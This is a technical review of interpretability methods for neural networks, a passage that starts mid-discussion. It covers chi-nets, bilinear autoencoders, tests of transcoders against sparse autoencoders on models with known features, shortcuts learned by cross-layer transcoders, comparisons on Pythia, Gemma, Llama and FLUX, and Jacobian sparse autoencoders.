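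Much of the simplicity comes from the network making little use of its depth. In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction strength involved the constant 1, which makes those layers almost linear. The network could compute a polynomial of degree 8, but it behaved much like one bilinear layer on top of linear ones. Consistent with this, a one-layer χ-net scored 83.8% accuracy, against 85.4% with three layers. It is still unknown how well the method would work on a network that relies on high-degree interactions, and Dooms and colleagues expect such networks to be harder to interpret.

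In the paper's own comparison, χ-nets are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than a ReLU baseline at every depth from one to four layers, although the abstract describes them as equal in accuracy to ordinary networks. Wide layers are also an obstacle, because memory use grows with the cube of the layer's dimension. At 4,096 dimensions, a single tensor would hold about 69 billion numbers. The error bound for deleting directions applies to the weights, not to the loss, and it doesn't account for which inputs are common, though the researchers plan to include this.

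### Attention and normalisation

χ-nets have no attention, and a transformer does. Sharkey worked out what happens in a one-layer transformer. The input to the MLP is the token's embedding plus whatever the attention heads have moved to that position. A quadratic function of this sum splits into terms that pair the embedding with itself, the embedding with a head's output, and two heads' outputs with each other. The weights of each term are fixed, but the attention scores multiply them. A nonlinear function called softmax computes these scores from the prompt, and it stays outside the algebra, as it does for transcoders.

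The expansion still gives usable results. *Weight-based Decomposition* lists the strongest three-part patterns in its one-layer model that end in a quotation mark and pass through a particular head. In 99 of the top 100, the first part is a verb of speech such as "say" or "whisper" and the second is a comma or colon.

That model had no normalisation layers. In most language models, normalisation is a further obstacle because its division isn't a polynomial operation. In a single layer without biases, dividing the input by $s$ changes the output along $r$ to $x^{\top}Qx/s^2$, which preserves the sign and relative sizes of all the interactions on that token. With biases, the linear terms are divided by $s$ and the constants are unchanged, so the balance between the terms changes from token to token. In a stack of layers, every divisor depends on what the earlier layers computed, and the whole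 network is no longer a polynomial. χ-nets avoid this by dividing by one average, which the researchers absorb into the weights after training.

### Bilinear autoencoders: the same form in the dictionary

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) use the same algebra but leave the model as it is and make the dictionary bilinear. Like an SAE, the dictionary decomposes static activations, so it doesn't show how any layer computes its output.

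An SAE rebuilds an activation vector $x$. A bilinear autoencoder rebuilds $xx^{\top}$, the table of all products of two entries of $x$, and its latents are quadratic:

$$z_i = x^{\top}M_ix$$

Here $M_i$ has the same role as an interaction matrix in a bilinear layer. A latent of this kind can respond to a curved region of the activation space. For example, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is constant on a circle. A single SAE latent cannot represent a circle because it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. However, $xx^{\top}$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish an activation vector from its opposite.

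Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. In the strictest version, every $M_i$ has rank one, so each latent is a single squared projection. In the composite version, each $M_i$ is a sparse mixture of such squares. The loosest version has no constraint on the mixture. Reconstruction error fell consistently as the constraint loosened, which suggests that single directions miss some of the structure in the activations.

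For most composite latents, five dimensions captured most of the structure. Latents in the unconstrained version were mostly high-rank, so the readable low-dimensional shapes appear only when the design imposes them. One latent is active on years, and another has opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place. The researchers have not yet run causal experiments to test whether the model uses any of these latents.

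In principle, the dictionary and the layer fit together. A bilinear layer's output along $r$ is a linear function of $xx^{\top}$, so if the autoencoder writes $xx^{\top}\approx\sum_i z_iM_i$, then

$$r\cdot y \approx \sum_i z_i\sum_{j,k}Q_{jk}(M_i)_{jk}$$

The inner sum is a fixed weight from latent $i$ to the output, and the pairs of features no longer appear separately from the latents. This would need both a bilinear dictionary and a model with bilinear layers.

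The choice of latents would still be a problem. These autoencoders are so simple that Dooms and colleagues could compare two of them exactly from their weights. When they changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the space that the latents covered agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. They conclude that finding the true decomposition matters less than finding one that is interpretable at a competitive reconstruction error.

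## Tests on models whose true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so nobody can check whether a dictionary has found them. Researchers therefore build test models whose true features they know in advance.

The simplest tests use synthetic activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and produced each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, setting the number of latents and the average number active to their true values. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

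As Shi and colleagues note, a test on synthetic activations can show that a method recovers the true features only for data generated in the same way. It also can't be used to compare SAEs with transcoders, because a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, and no layer computed these activations.

### A language model with known parts

Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer, a small language model that does have such layers. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and they trained it on TinyStories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK step keeps only the 8 most active on each token:

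$$y = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

A neuron's key is its row of $V_{\text{in}}$, and its value is its column of $V_{\text{out}}$. The values are known, and the output is a sparse sum of them, the structure that SAEs and transcoders both assume.

The test also requires neurons that are worth recovering, since ordinary networks have known neurons too. On the detection test, the Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for those from an equally wide model without the TopK step. Individual neurons in the Sparse Transformer respond to planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Small groups of neurons also account for individual predictions. For 15 of 16 prompts, the researchers could keep 50 or fewer MLP neurons, delete the rest, and retain at least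 95% of the predicted word's probability. The median number needed was 12.

### Transcoder against SAE on the same layer

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five MLPs, both with the MLP's output as their target. Both had 8,192 latents and kept 8 active, matching the layer.

The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE. To measure recovery, the researchers found the most similar decoder vector $d_j$ for each true value vector $v_i$ and averaged the similarities:

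$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(v_i,d_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Randomly oriented vectors in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder's encoder vectors also had an average similarity of 0.564 to the true keys. The SAE can't recover the keys, because it never receives the MLP's input.

The ranking held when the researchers changed the number of active latents and the type of dictionary. (In a Matryoshka dictionary, smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one also have to work.) These are averages over three training runs, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above:

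| Dictionary | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder value similarity | SAE value similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder is clearly better, but its recovery is far from perfect. Its average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. All the latents might be about that far off, or some might match almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The transcoder accounts for 99% of the output's variance but still misses much of the true basis. One likely reason is that errors on rare neurons hardly affect the variance, whereas the similarity score counts every neuron equally.

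### Why the transcoder does better

Korznikov and colleagues call the result counterintuitive, since the SAE receives its target as input and the transcoder has to compute its target from a different input. An SAE can reach a low error with latents that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to how the layer works. The researchers think the transcoder's harder task, reproducing the layer's behaviour across its inputs, rules out such solutions.

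The test arguably favours the transcoder, because the Sparse Transformer's MLP and a TopK transcoder both consist of a linear map, a TopK step and a second linear map. A transcoder with as many units as the MLP could copy the layer exactly, which it couldn't do with an ordinary MLP.

The researchers reply that the layer fits the SAE's assumptions just as well, since the true value vectors would be a perfect dictionary for its output. They add that the transcoder no longer has exactly the layer's form when it has 4 or 16 active latents, or when it uses BatchTopK or Matryoshka. In all these cases, the transcoder's value similarity was still at least 1.5 times the SAE's.

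This answers only part of the objection. In every version, the transcoder's encoder receives the same vector as the true keys and applies the same kind of linear map. The SAE's decoder could hold the true values, but its encoder would still have to infer from 256 numbers which 8 of 8,192 neurons were active. Suppose the value vectors point in random directions, seven neurons are active with strength 1, and an eighth has strength 0.5. Projecting the output onto the eighth neuron's value vector gives about 0.5, but some of the thousands of inactive neurons give readings as high as about 0.65 because their value vectors overlap with those of the active neurons. A TopK step would therefore often pick the wrong neuron. A trained encoder can do better than this simple projection, but it still has to deal with the overlap, which the transcoder's encoder does not.

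So the experiment supports the claim that a transcoder identifies a layer's units better than an SAE does when the layer consists of sparse units that each read one direction and write another. It doesn't show that ordinary MLPs consist of such units.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. The dense neurons became polysemantic. On average, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what activated a dense one. One dense neuron had four unrelated functions, including ones related to body parts and expressions of time. Training SAEs and transcoders on this dense layer would be a more realistic test of whether they can recover known features from superposition, because the layer would not share the transcoder's shape.

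### How a sparsity penalty can reward the wrong mechanism

In the main comparison, both dictionaries had the same number of active units as the real layer, so neither could gain by using fewer. Olah's toy model shows what happens when a transcoder can gain by using fewer active units.

The layer computes $|x_i|$ for each coordinate of its input. Most coordinates are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. When 5% of the data are copies of the point $p=(1,1,1,0,\dots,0)$, the transcoder adds a latent that memorises $p$.

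The latents for the first three coordinates then have to change too, because they would otherwise be active at $p$ and make the output too large. Olah found that they had rotated to stay inactive there. In an idealised version, the latent for $x_1$ might have the encoder vector $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. Its activation is 1 at $(1,0,0)$, as it should be, and 0 at $p$. But at $(1,1,0)$, the latents for $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have an activation of ½, so the transcoder outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ while the layer outputs $(1,1,0)$. This error adds little to the training loss because inputs with exactly two of these three coordinates nonzero are rare.

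The benefit comes from the sparsity penalty. With the $\tanh$ penalty that Olah uses, each strongly active latent adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, so having one active latent at $p$ instead of three lowers the loss there by about $2\lambda$. If copies of $p$ make up a fraction $r$ of the data, the average reduction is about $2\lambda r$. This agrees with Olah's experiments, in which the product of the penalty and the amount of repetition determined whether the extra latent formed.

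The toy model shows that a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original layer doesn't have, even when that layer is very simple. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Real text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences, but language models probably memorise some of these themselves, so a latent that responds to one repeated passage might accurately describe the model.

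### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. With a weight $\mu$, the loss gains the term

$$\mu\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}(x)-J_{\text{TC}}(x)\|_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

At $p$, the two Jacobians are the identity matrix and the matrix of ones from the earlier example. They differ by 1 in six entries, so the new term is $6\mu$. The memorising latent reduces the sparsity penalty by $2\lambda$, so in this idealised case it raises the total loss whenever $\mu$ is above $\lambda/3$.

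Computing a full Jacobian for every training example would be very expensive. Olah avoids this by using a random vector. If $A$ is the difference between the two Jacobians and $v$ is a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions, then

$$\|A\|_F^2 = n\,\mathbb{E}_v\|Av\|^2$$

so a single random direction gives an unbiased estimate. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, can calculate what the estimate needs without building the whole matrix.

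In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent but left the latents for the first three coordinates slightly rotated. Olah also notes that a transcoder can largely avoid the sparsity penalty by using a latent with large weights and a very negative bias, which can contribute a large derivative while barely being active. The $\tanh$ penalty reduces the benefit of this, and he suggests that also penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian might help.

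Choosing the right strength for the new term is harder on a real network. For a feature spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. The transcoder should match only the large one. Standard transcoders seem to match only part of the Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the match on real models comes mainly from latents that resemble single neurons.

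### How a cross-layer transcoder can turn two steps into one

Because its latents also write to later layers, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can leave out a step altogether.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a two-layer model whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true, or $(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d)$. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

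$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. In the opposite case, $f$ is 1. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer then combines the results:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Every value has its own dimension in the residual stream.

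The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs with a true answer, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding values.

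A circuit diagram based on this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer directly. But the original model needs the second step, since it can't produce the answer when its second-layer neuron is removed. Separate transcoders for the two layers kept that step. The second one learned a latent that reads $e$ through $h$ and is active only when the answer is true.

### Counting active latents

At its extreme, the shortcut could become a complete lookup table. A first-layer latent such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c+d-3)$ is active on only one of the 16 inputs. Twelve such latents would be enough, one for each input where the model computes any nonzero value, and each would write the right values for both layers.

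| Inputs | Number of inputs | Active units in the original circuit | Active latents in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Separate transcoders could achieve part of this saving, since the first could use the same lookup table for $e$ to $h$. But the second would still need an active latent on the four inputs with a true answer, which only the CLT can avoid. This raises the average by 0.25, to 1.

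The trained CLT is less sparse than this ideal. It had one active latent on inputs with a true answer and two or three on the others, for an average of about two, compared with 1.25 in the original circuit. So training did not find the sparsest solution, and the total number of active latents doesn't explain why it found this one.

The researchers' more general argument is that adding a step increases the penalty. Suppose a first-layer latent detects a true case, has an activation of 1, and writes 1 to both $e$ and $g$. Its decoder norm is $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. If it also writes 1 to $i$, the joint norm rises to $\sqrt3$, or 1.73. Using a separate second-layer latent for $i$ would bring the total to 2.41. The $\tanh$ in the usual penalty makes the difference larger.

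To fix this, the researchers favor summing a latent's decoder norms layer by layer. The shortcut's penalty would then be $1.41+1=2.41$, the same as the separate latent's. This would remove the incentive to skip a step without adding an incentive to keep it. The researchers hadn't tested the change, but a commenter on their forum post who had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little effect on how active latents were distributed across layers.

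Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. That would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a CLT could still merge steps that are close together.

The shortcut uses the same property that makes CLTs attractive, since one latent with several decoders is the right description of cross-layer superposition. The researchers propose telling the two cases apart by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the later layers only reinforce a feature, but break if they use an intermediate result.

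### Signs of shortcuts in real language models

The researchers also looked for the same pattern in trained models. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer, and trained the per-layer transcoders jointly to make the comparison fair. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active latents in every layer.

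One test on Gemma 2 2B measured how much the latents in each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly evenly with depth. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of it came from the first two layers. The test used existing dictionaries, so differences in how they were trained may explain some of the gap.

In a case study on the same model, per-layer transcoders and the CLT gave different explanations of why the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. With the per-layer transcoders, the prediction appeared to come mainly from two general mechanisms, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in lists, with a little memorisation as well. The CLT had no counterpart to the present-tense latents. Its graph ran mostly from latents in the first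 two layers directly to "sell", as if the model had simply memorised the text.

The researchers tested whether the present-tense latents generalized to new prompts. The latents were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and were not active in any of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented.

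This is good evidence that the latents correspond to something the model can use beyond one memorised text, but weaker evidence about what the model does on the licence itself. The researchers acknowledge that, without a known answer, the CLT might describe the memorisation correctly, and the intermediate steps shown by the per-layer transcoders might not exist in the model. They also note that lookup tables are easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impractical for the enormous range of inputs a real model receives.

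### Is faithfulness more than getting new inputs right?

One commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original model give different outputs, and suggested trying numbers other than 1 and −1. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, but he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, yet a description of how one model multiplies would be wrong about the other. The reader accepted the definition but repeated that only the wrong predictions mattered.

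We can do the reader's test by hand for the idealised lookup table above, using $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$. In the original model, $e$ is 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so $i$ is 1. In the lookup table, every latent that writes to $i$ is 0, so $i$ is 0. A transcoder that had learned the real second step would give the right answer, provided it received the right values of $e$ to $h$. The shortcut therefore fails by either standard in this case.

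The stricter standard still matters when researchers intervene inside a model. Deleting $e$ on an ordinary true case breaks the original model's answer, but the lookup table would predict no change because its answer doesn't pass through $e$. Even two perfect multipliers would respond differently if someone changed an intermediate sum.

Another reader wondered whether it matters which circuit a CLT shows if the reconstruction is perfect, and thought the licence example might be one case where the CLT missed a feature. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show people how the model solved the task, and that the loss function makes such omissions systematic. He said the team was working on more case studies. These are needed to support the argument, because so far only the toy model has a known circuit to compare with.

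### When the true mechanism is not the sparsest one

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a transcoder can't learn convenient but unfaithful solutions because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour. That explanation is too strong, since Olah's transcoder did learn one, but the experimental results are compatible with each other. In the Sparse Transformer, the dictionary's sparsity matched the layer's own. In the other two models, the dictionary could lower the loss by describing some inputs with fewer active units than the real mechanism uses.

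The Sparse Transformer results offer a small test of this reading. When the transcoder was limited to 4 active latents, half as many as the layer has active neurons, its similarity to the true values fell from 0.709 to 0.661, and its similarity to the true keys fell from 0.564 to 0.493. With 16 active latents, both rose slightly. Too much sparsity therefore made the transcoder less accurate, but it still beat the SAE each time.

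Transcoders for ordinary MLPs usually have far fewer active latents than the MLP has active neurons, so they are closer to the case with 4 latents, and probably much sparser still. That may be the right level of sparsity if the MLP's neurons are mixtures of a few sparse features, but researchers can't set it to a known true value as they could here. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that their result may also favour crosscoders. The Boolean model is a reason to doubt that for CLTs, which are also trained to be sparse and have more ways to skip intermediate steps.

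## Direct comparisons of transcoders and sparse autoencoders on trained models

Korznikov and colleagues knew the Sparse Transformer's true units, so they could measure how closely each dictionary matched them. Researchers studying ordinary trained models have to rely on indirect scores, chiefly L0, replacement error and interpretability ratings. Transcoders often match or beat SAEs on these scores, but the outcome depends on where the SAE is placed, how it was trained, and whether the transcoder has a skip path.

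### The first comparison

Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random latents from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE at the same layer. They shuffled the two sets and looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly. They checked which dictionary each latent came from only after judging all of them.

| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
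| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The transcoder had 41 interpretable latents and the SAE had 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about four. But 16 of the SAE's interpretable latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's. This may be because the MLP's input carries the identity of the current token, which the SAE has to reconstruct whether or not the MLP uses it.

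The second test measured sparsity against loss on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, Dunefsky and colleagues trained several transcoders and SAEs with different sparsity penalties, then measured replacement error on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, to save compute, the researchers chose the learning rate by testing transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched the transcoders.

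The SAEs in this second test read and reconstructed the MLP's output, whereas the SAE in the blind rating read the MLP's input. The texts that activate a latent depend only on its encoder, and a transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, so the SAE in the blind rating read that vector too. The loss test needs dictionaries that produce the same vector, and transcoders and SAEs on the MLP's output both reconstruct that output. An SAE on the input would be a different intervention, because its errors would pass through the MLP before reaching the rest of the model.

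However, this means that no SAE was used in both tests. Transcoder latents were about as readable as those of one kind of SAE, and transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as another kind did. Neither test measured how readable the MLP-output SAEs' latents were.

### The opposite result on Gemma

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found that transcoders on Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP's output did at the same L0. The training differed only in two settings for the SAE's encoder, which don't suit a transcoder because they assume that the input and output lie in the same space.

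They offer four possible explanations:

- Transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to newer designs. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs and GPT-2 doesn't.
- JumpReLU, the activation function they used, may help SAEs more than transcoders.
- One of the two teams may have made a mistake in its code.
- Other improvements in training may have helped SAEs more. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues used an unusually low learning rate and none of the usual methods for preventing dead latents, which are never active.

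The researchers didn't test these explanations separately. If the last one is correct, the earlier result is less impressive, because the transcoders beat SAEs that were weak by later standards.

### Skip transcoders against SAEs

Paulo and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with newer training methods and automated scoring. They trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, but report only SAEs and skip transcoders for Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. All the SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs. Every dictionary used TopK, and they trained on 8 billion tokens, from the Pile for the Pythia models and from RedPajama v2 for the other two.

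To score a latent, they gave 40 short passages in which the latent was active to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a description. The passages came in equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, so the description had to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. The same model then used the description to judge 50 passages where the latent was active and 50 where it wasn't. The fuzzing and detection scores below are averages over 500 latents. The dictionaries had 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, 65,536 for Pythia-410M and 131,072 for the other two models.

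| Model and active latents | Dictionary | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 1.10 |
| | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 1.23 |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.79 |
| | Transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | 1.46 |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.49 |
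| | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 1.50 |
| | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 1.60 |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.53 |

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports that transcoders had better interpretability scores than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But on Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, the plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE. Only the skip transcoder beat the SAE on both interpretability and loss.

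In separate measurements on six layers of Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder did slightly worse than the SAE in all but the first layer, where they tied. In the other five, it explained 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points less of the variance and raised the loss slightly more. The skip transcoder explained more variance than the SAE in all six. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) focuses on skip transcoders for these reasons.

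The plain transcoder's result with 64 active latents is odd. Allowing more active latents should make the MLP easier to imitate, and the SAE and the skip transcoder both improved, but the plain transcoder's loss increase rose from 1.23% to 1.46%. That suggests a training problem, so the size of this gap probably doesn't mean much.

The skip transcoder's advantage also needs some qualification, because neither measure counts the skip path. L0 counts only latents, although the skip path is active on every token. The interpretability scores also cover only latents, so they leave out any computation that has moved into the skip path's unlabelled matrix. This part can be substantial. In one middle layer of Pythia-160M, a transcoder with a skip path explained 87.4% of the variance, compared with 74.3% for one without. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the skip path with a simple linear approximation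 of the MLP, which would help show how much of the computation the latents perform.

The Gemma result has a different weakness. In the four layers examined, the SAEs explained only 17% to 22% of the variance, while the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. On Llama, SAEs of the same type explained 58% to 93%. An SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct, so the low figures on Gemma suggest that something went wrong in training. I therefore put little weight on the large difference in loss for Gemma, especially since Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs beat plain transcoders on the same model.

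### Why the gap in readability varies

Paulo and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder had fuzzing scores 4 to 15 points higher than SAEs, but the blind rating found almost no difference. Both results could be right, because the SAEs in the two comparisons read different vectors. A transcoder's latents respond to the MLP's input, which includes the current token and the outputs of earlier layers. If patterns in the input are easier to describe, any dictionary that reads the input, including an SAE, will score higher. Scoring an MLP-input SAE by the same automated method would test this.

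The choice of examples may matter too. Dunefsky and colleagues looked only at the texts that activated each latent most strongly, where most latents look coherent. Paulo and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations and found that descriptions of SAE latents lost accuracy faster than descriptions of transcoder latents as activations weakened. The transcoder descriptions also produced fewer false positives. So part of the transcoders' advantage may appear at weak activations, which the human raters never saw.

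### Probing and absorption

Paulo and colleagues also used SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. One test, sparse probing, measures how accurately a classifier can identify properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, using only a few latents. On Pythia-160M, the average accuracy over six layers was about 67% for SAEs, 68% for plain transcoders and 70% for skip transcoders. On Llama, the best-scoring method varied by layer. On Gemma, SAEs scored 1 to 4 points higher than transcoders in all three layers with scores for both, even though the SAEs explained little of the variance.

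The researchers were surprised that transcoders did this well. An SAE has to preserve the information in its input, but a transcoder needs only the information that helps it predict the MLP's output.

Feature absorption is a known fault of sparse dictionaries. A dictionary may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the first latent doesn't activate on "lion" because the second also represents the starting L, describing the first as a starts-with-L latent is wrong in a way that is hard to notice.

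The measurements don't support the claim, made in the introduction to the paper's second version (February 2025), that transcoders improve absorption. On Pythia-160M, the SAE had less absorption than the plain transcoder in four of six layers, including one where the scores were 19% and 62%. Across all three models tested, the SAE had less absorption than the skip transcoder in 11 of 18 layers. The uncertainties are often 15 to 25 points, and the main text describes the two kinds of dictionary as similar. Paulo and colleagues didn't expect an improvement, because a transcoder changes what the dictionary predicts but keeps the same pressure towards sparsity.

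### A matched test on an image generator

*DifFRACT* makes a more closely matched comparison on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns noise into a picture over a few denoising steps. The model's first 19 blocks process the text prompt and the image in separate streams, each with its own MLPs. The researchers studied both streams in an early, a middle and a late block, for a total of six configurations.

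Each of the six configurations had three transcoders and three SAEs, trained with increasing sparsity penalties. The transcoders and SAEs shared an architecture, a training setup and a target, the MLP's output, and differed only in the encoder's input. At matched L0, the transcoders had similar or modestly lower reconstruction error in every configuration.

Both kinds also received the current denoising step, which changes what the MLP's input looks like. Without this information, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. The comparison measures only reconstruction error, not how much each replacement would alter the finished picture.

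These transcoders had no skip path, so their results can be compared with those of other plain transcoders. Plain transcoders matched or beat MLP-output SAEs in the two studies that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, *DifFRACT* and the study by Dunefsky and colleagues. They did slightly worse with TopK on Pythia-160M and worse with JumpReLU on Gemma. This fits the suggestion by Lieberum and colleagues that newer activation functions help SAEs more than transcoders. But the studies differ in many other ways, and transcoders with TopK clearly beat SAEs on the Sparse Transformer, whose MLPs also use TopK.

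Shabalin and Piotrowski mention that researchers also came to prefer transcoders because these gave a lower KL divergence than MLP-output SAEs at a similar FVU. In the layer-by-layer results on Pythia-160M, however, the plain transcoder was slightly worse on both variance and loss.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAEs and make the connections between them sparse. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and add a penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

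Let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the latents of the two SAEs. To get from one to the other, the researchers decode $s_x$ into an MLP input, run the real MLP, and encode the result. The penalty applies to the Jacobian of this map. Both SAEs use TopK with $k$ active latents, and the training loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|$$

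With $\lambda=0$, this trains two ordinary SAEs.

The penalty favours output latents that line up with the input latents they come from. Suppose the MLP copies two features, and each has its own latent in both the input and output SAEs. The Jacobian is then the identity matrix, and its absolute entries add up to 2. If the output SAE instead used two directions rotated by 45 degrees, it could describe the same plane (ignoring the constraint that activations can't be negative). But every entry of the Jacobian would then be about 0.71 in size, for a total of 2.83.

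With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so with $k=32$ at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. For a plain MLP, the researchers calculate this small block directly:

$$J = E_y\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma')\,W_{\text{in}}\,D_x$$

$D_x$ holds the decoder vectors of the active input latents, $E_y$ holds the encoder vectors of the active output latents, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

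The main experiments used layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with 300 million training tokens and $k=32$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the Jacobian sparser but eventually harms reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. At about $\lambda=0.5$, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs, and the model's loss was only slightly worse. Fuzzing scores were about the same for both kinds of SAE. Latents joined by the largest entries generally made sense as pairs, but Farnik and colleagues consider these pairs hard to interpret properly and leave that to future work.

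### Trained and random models

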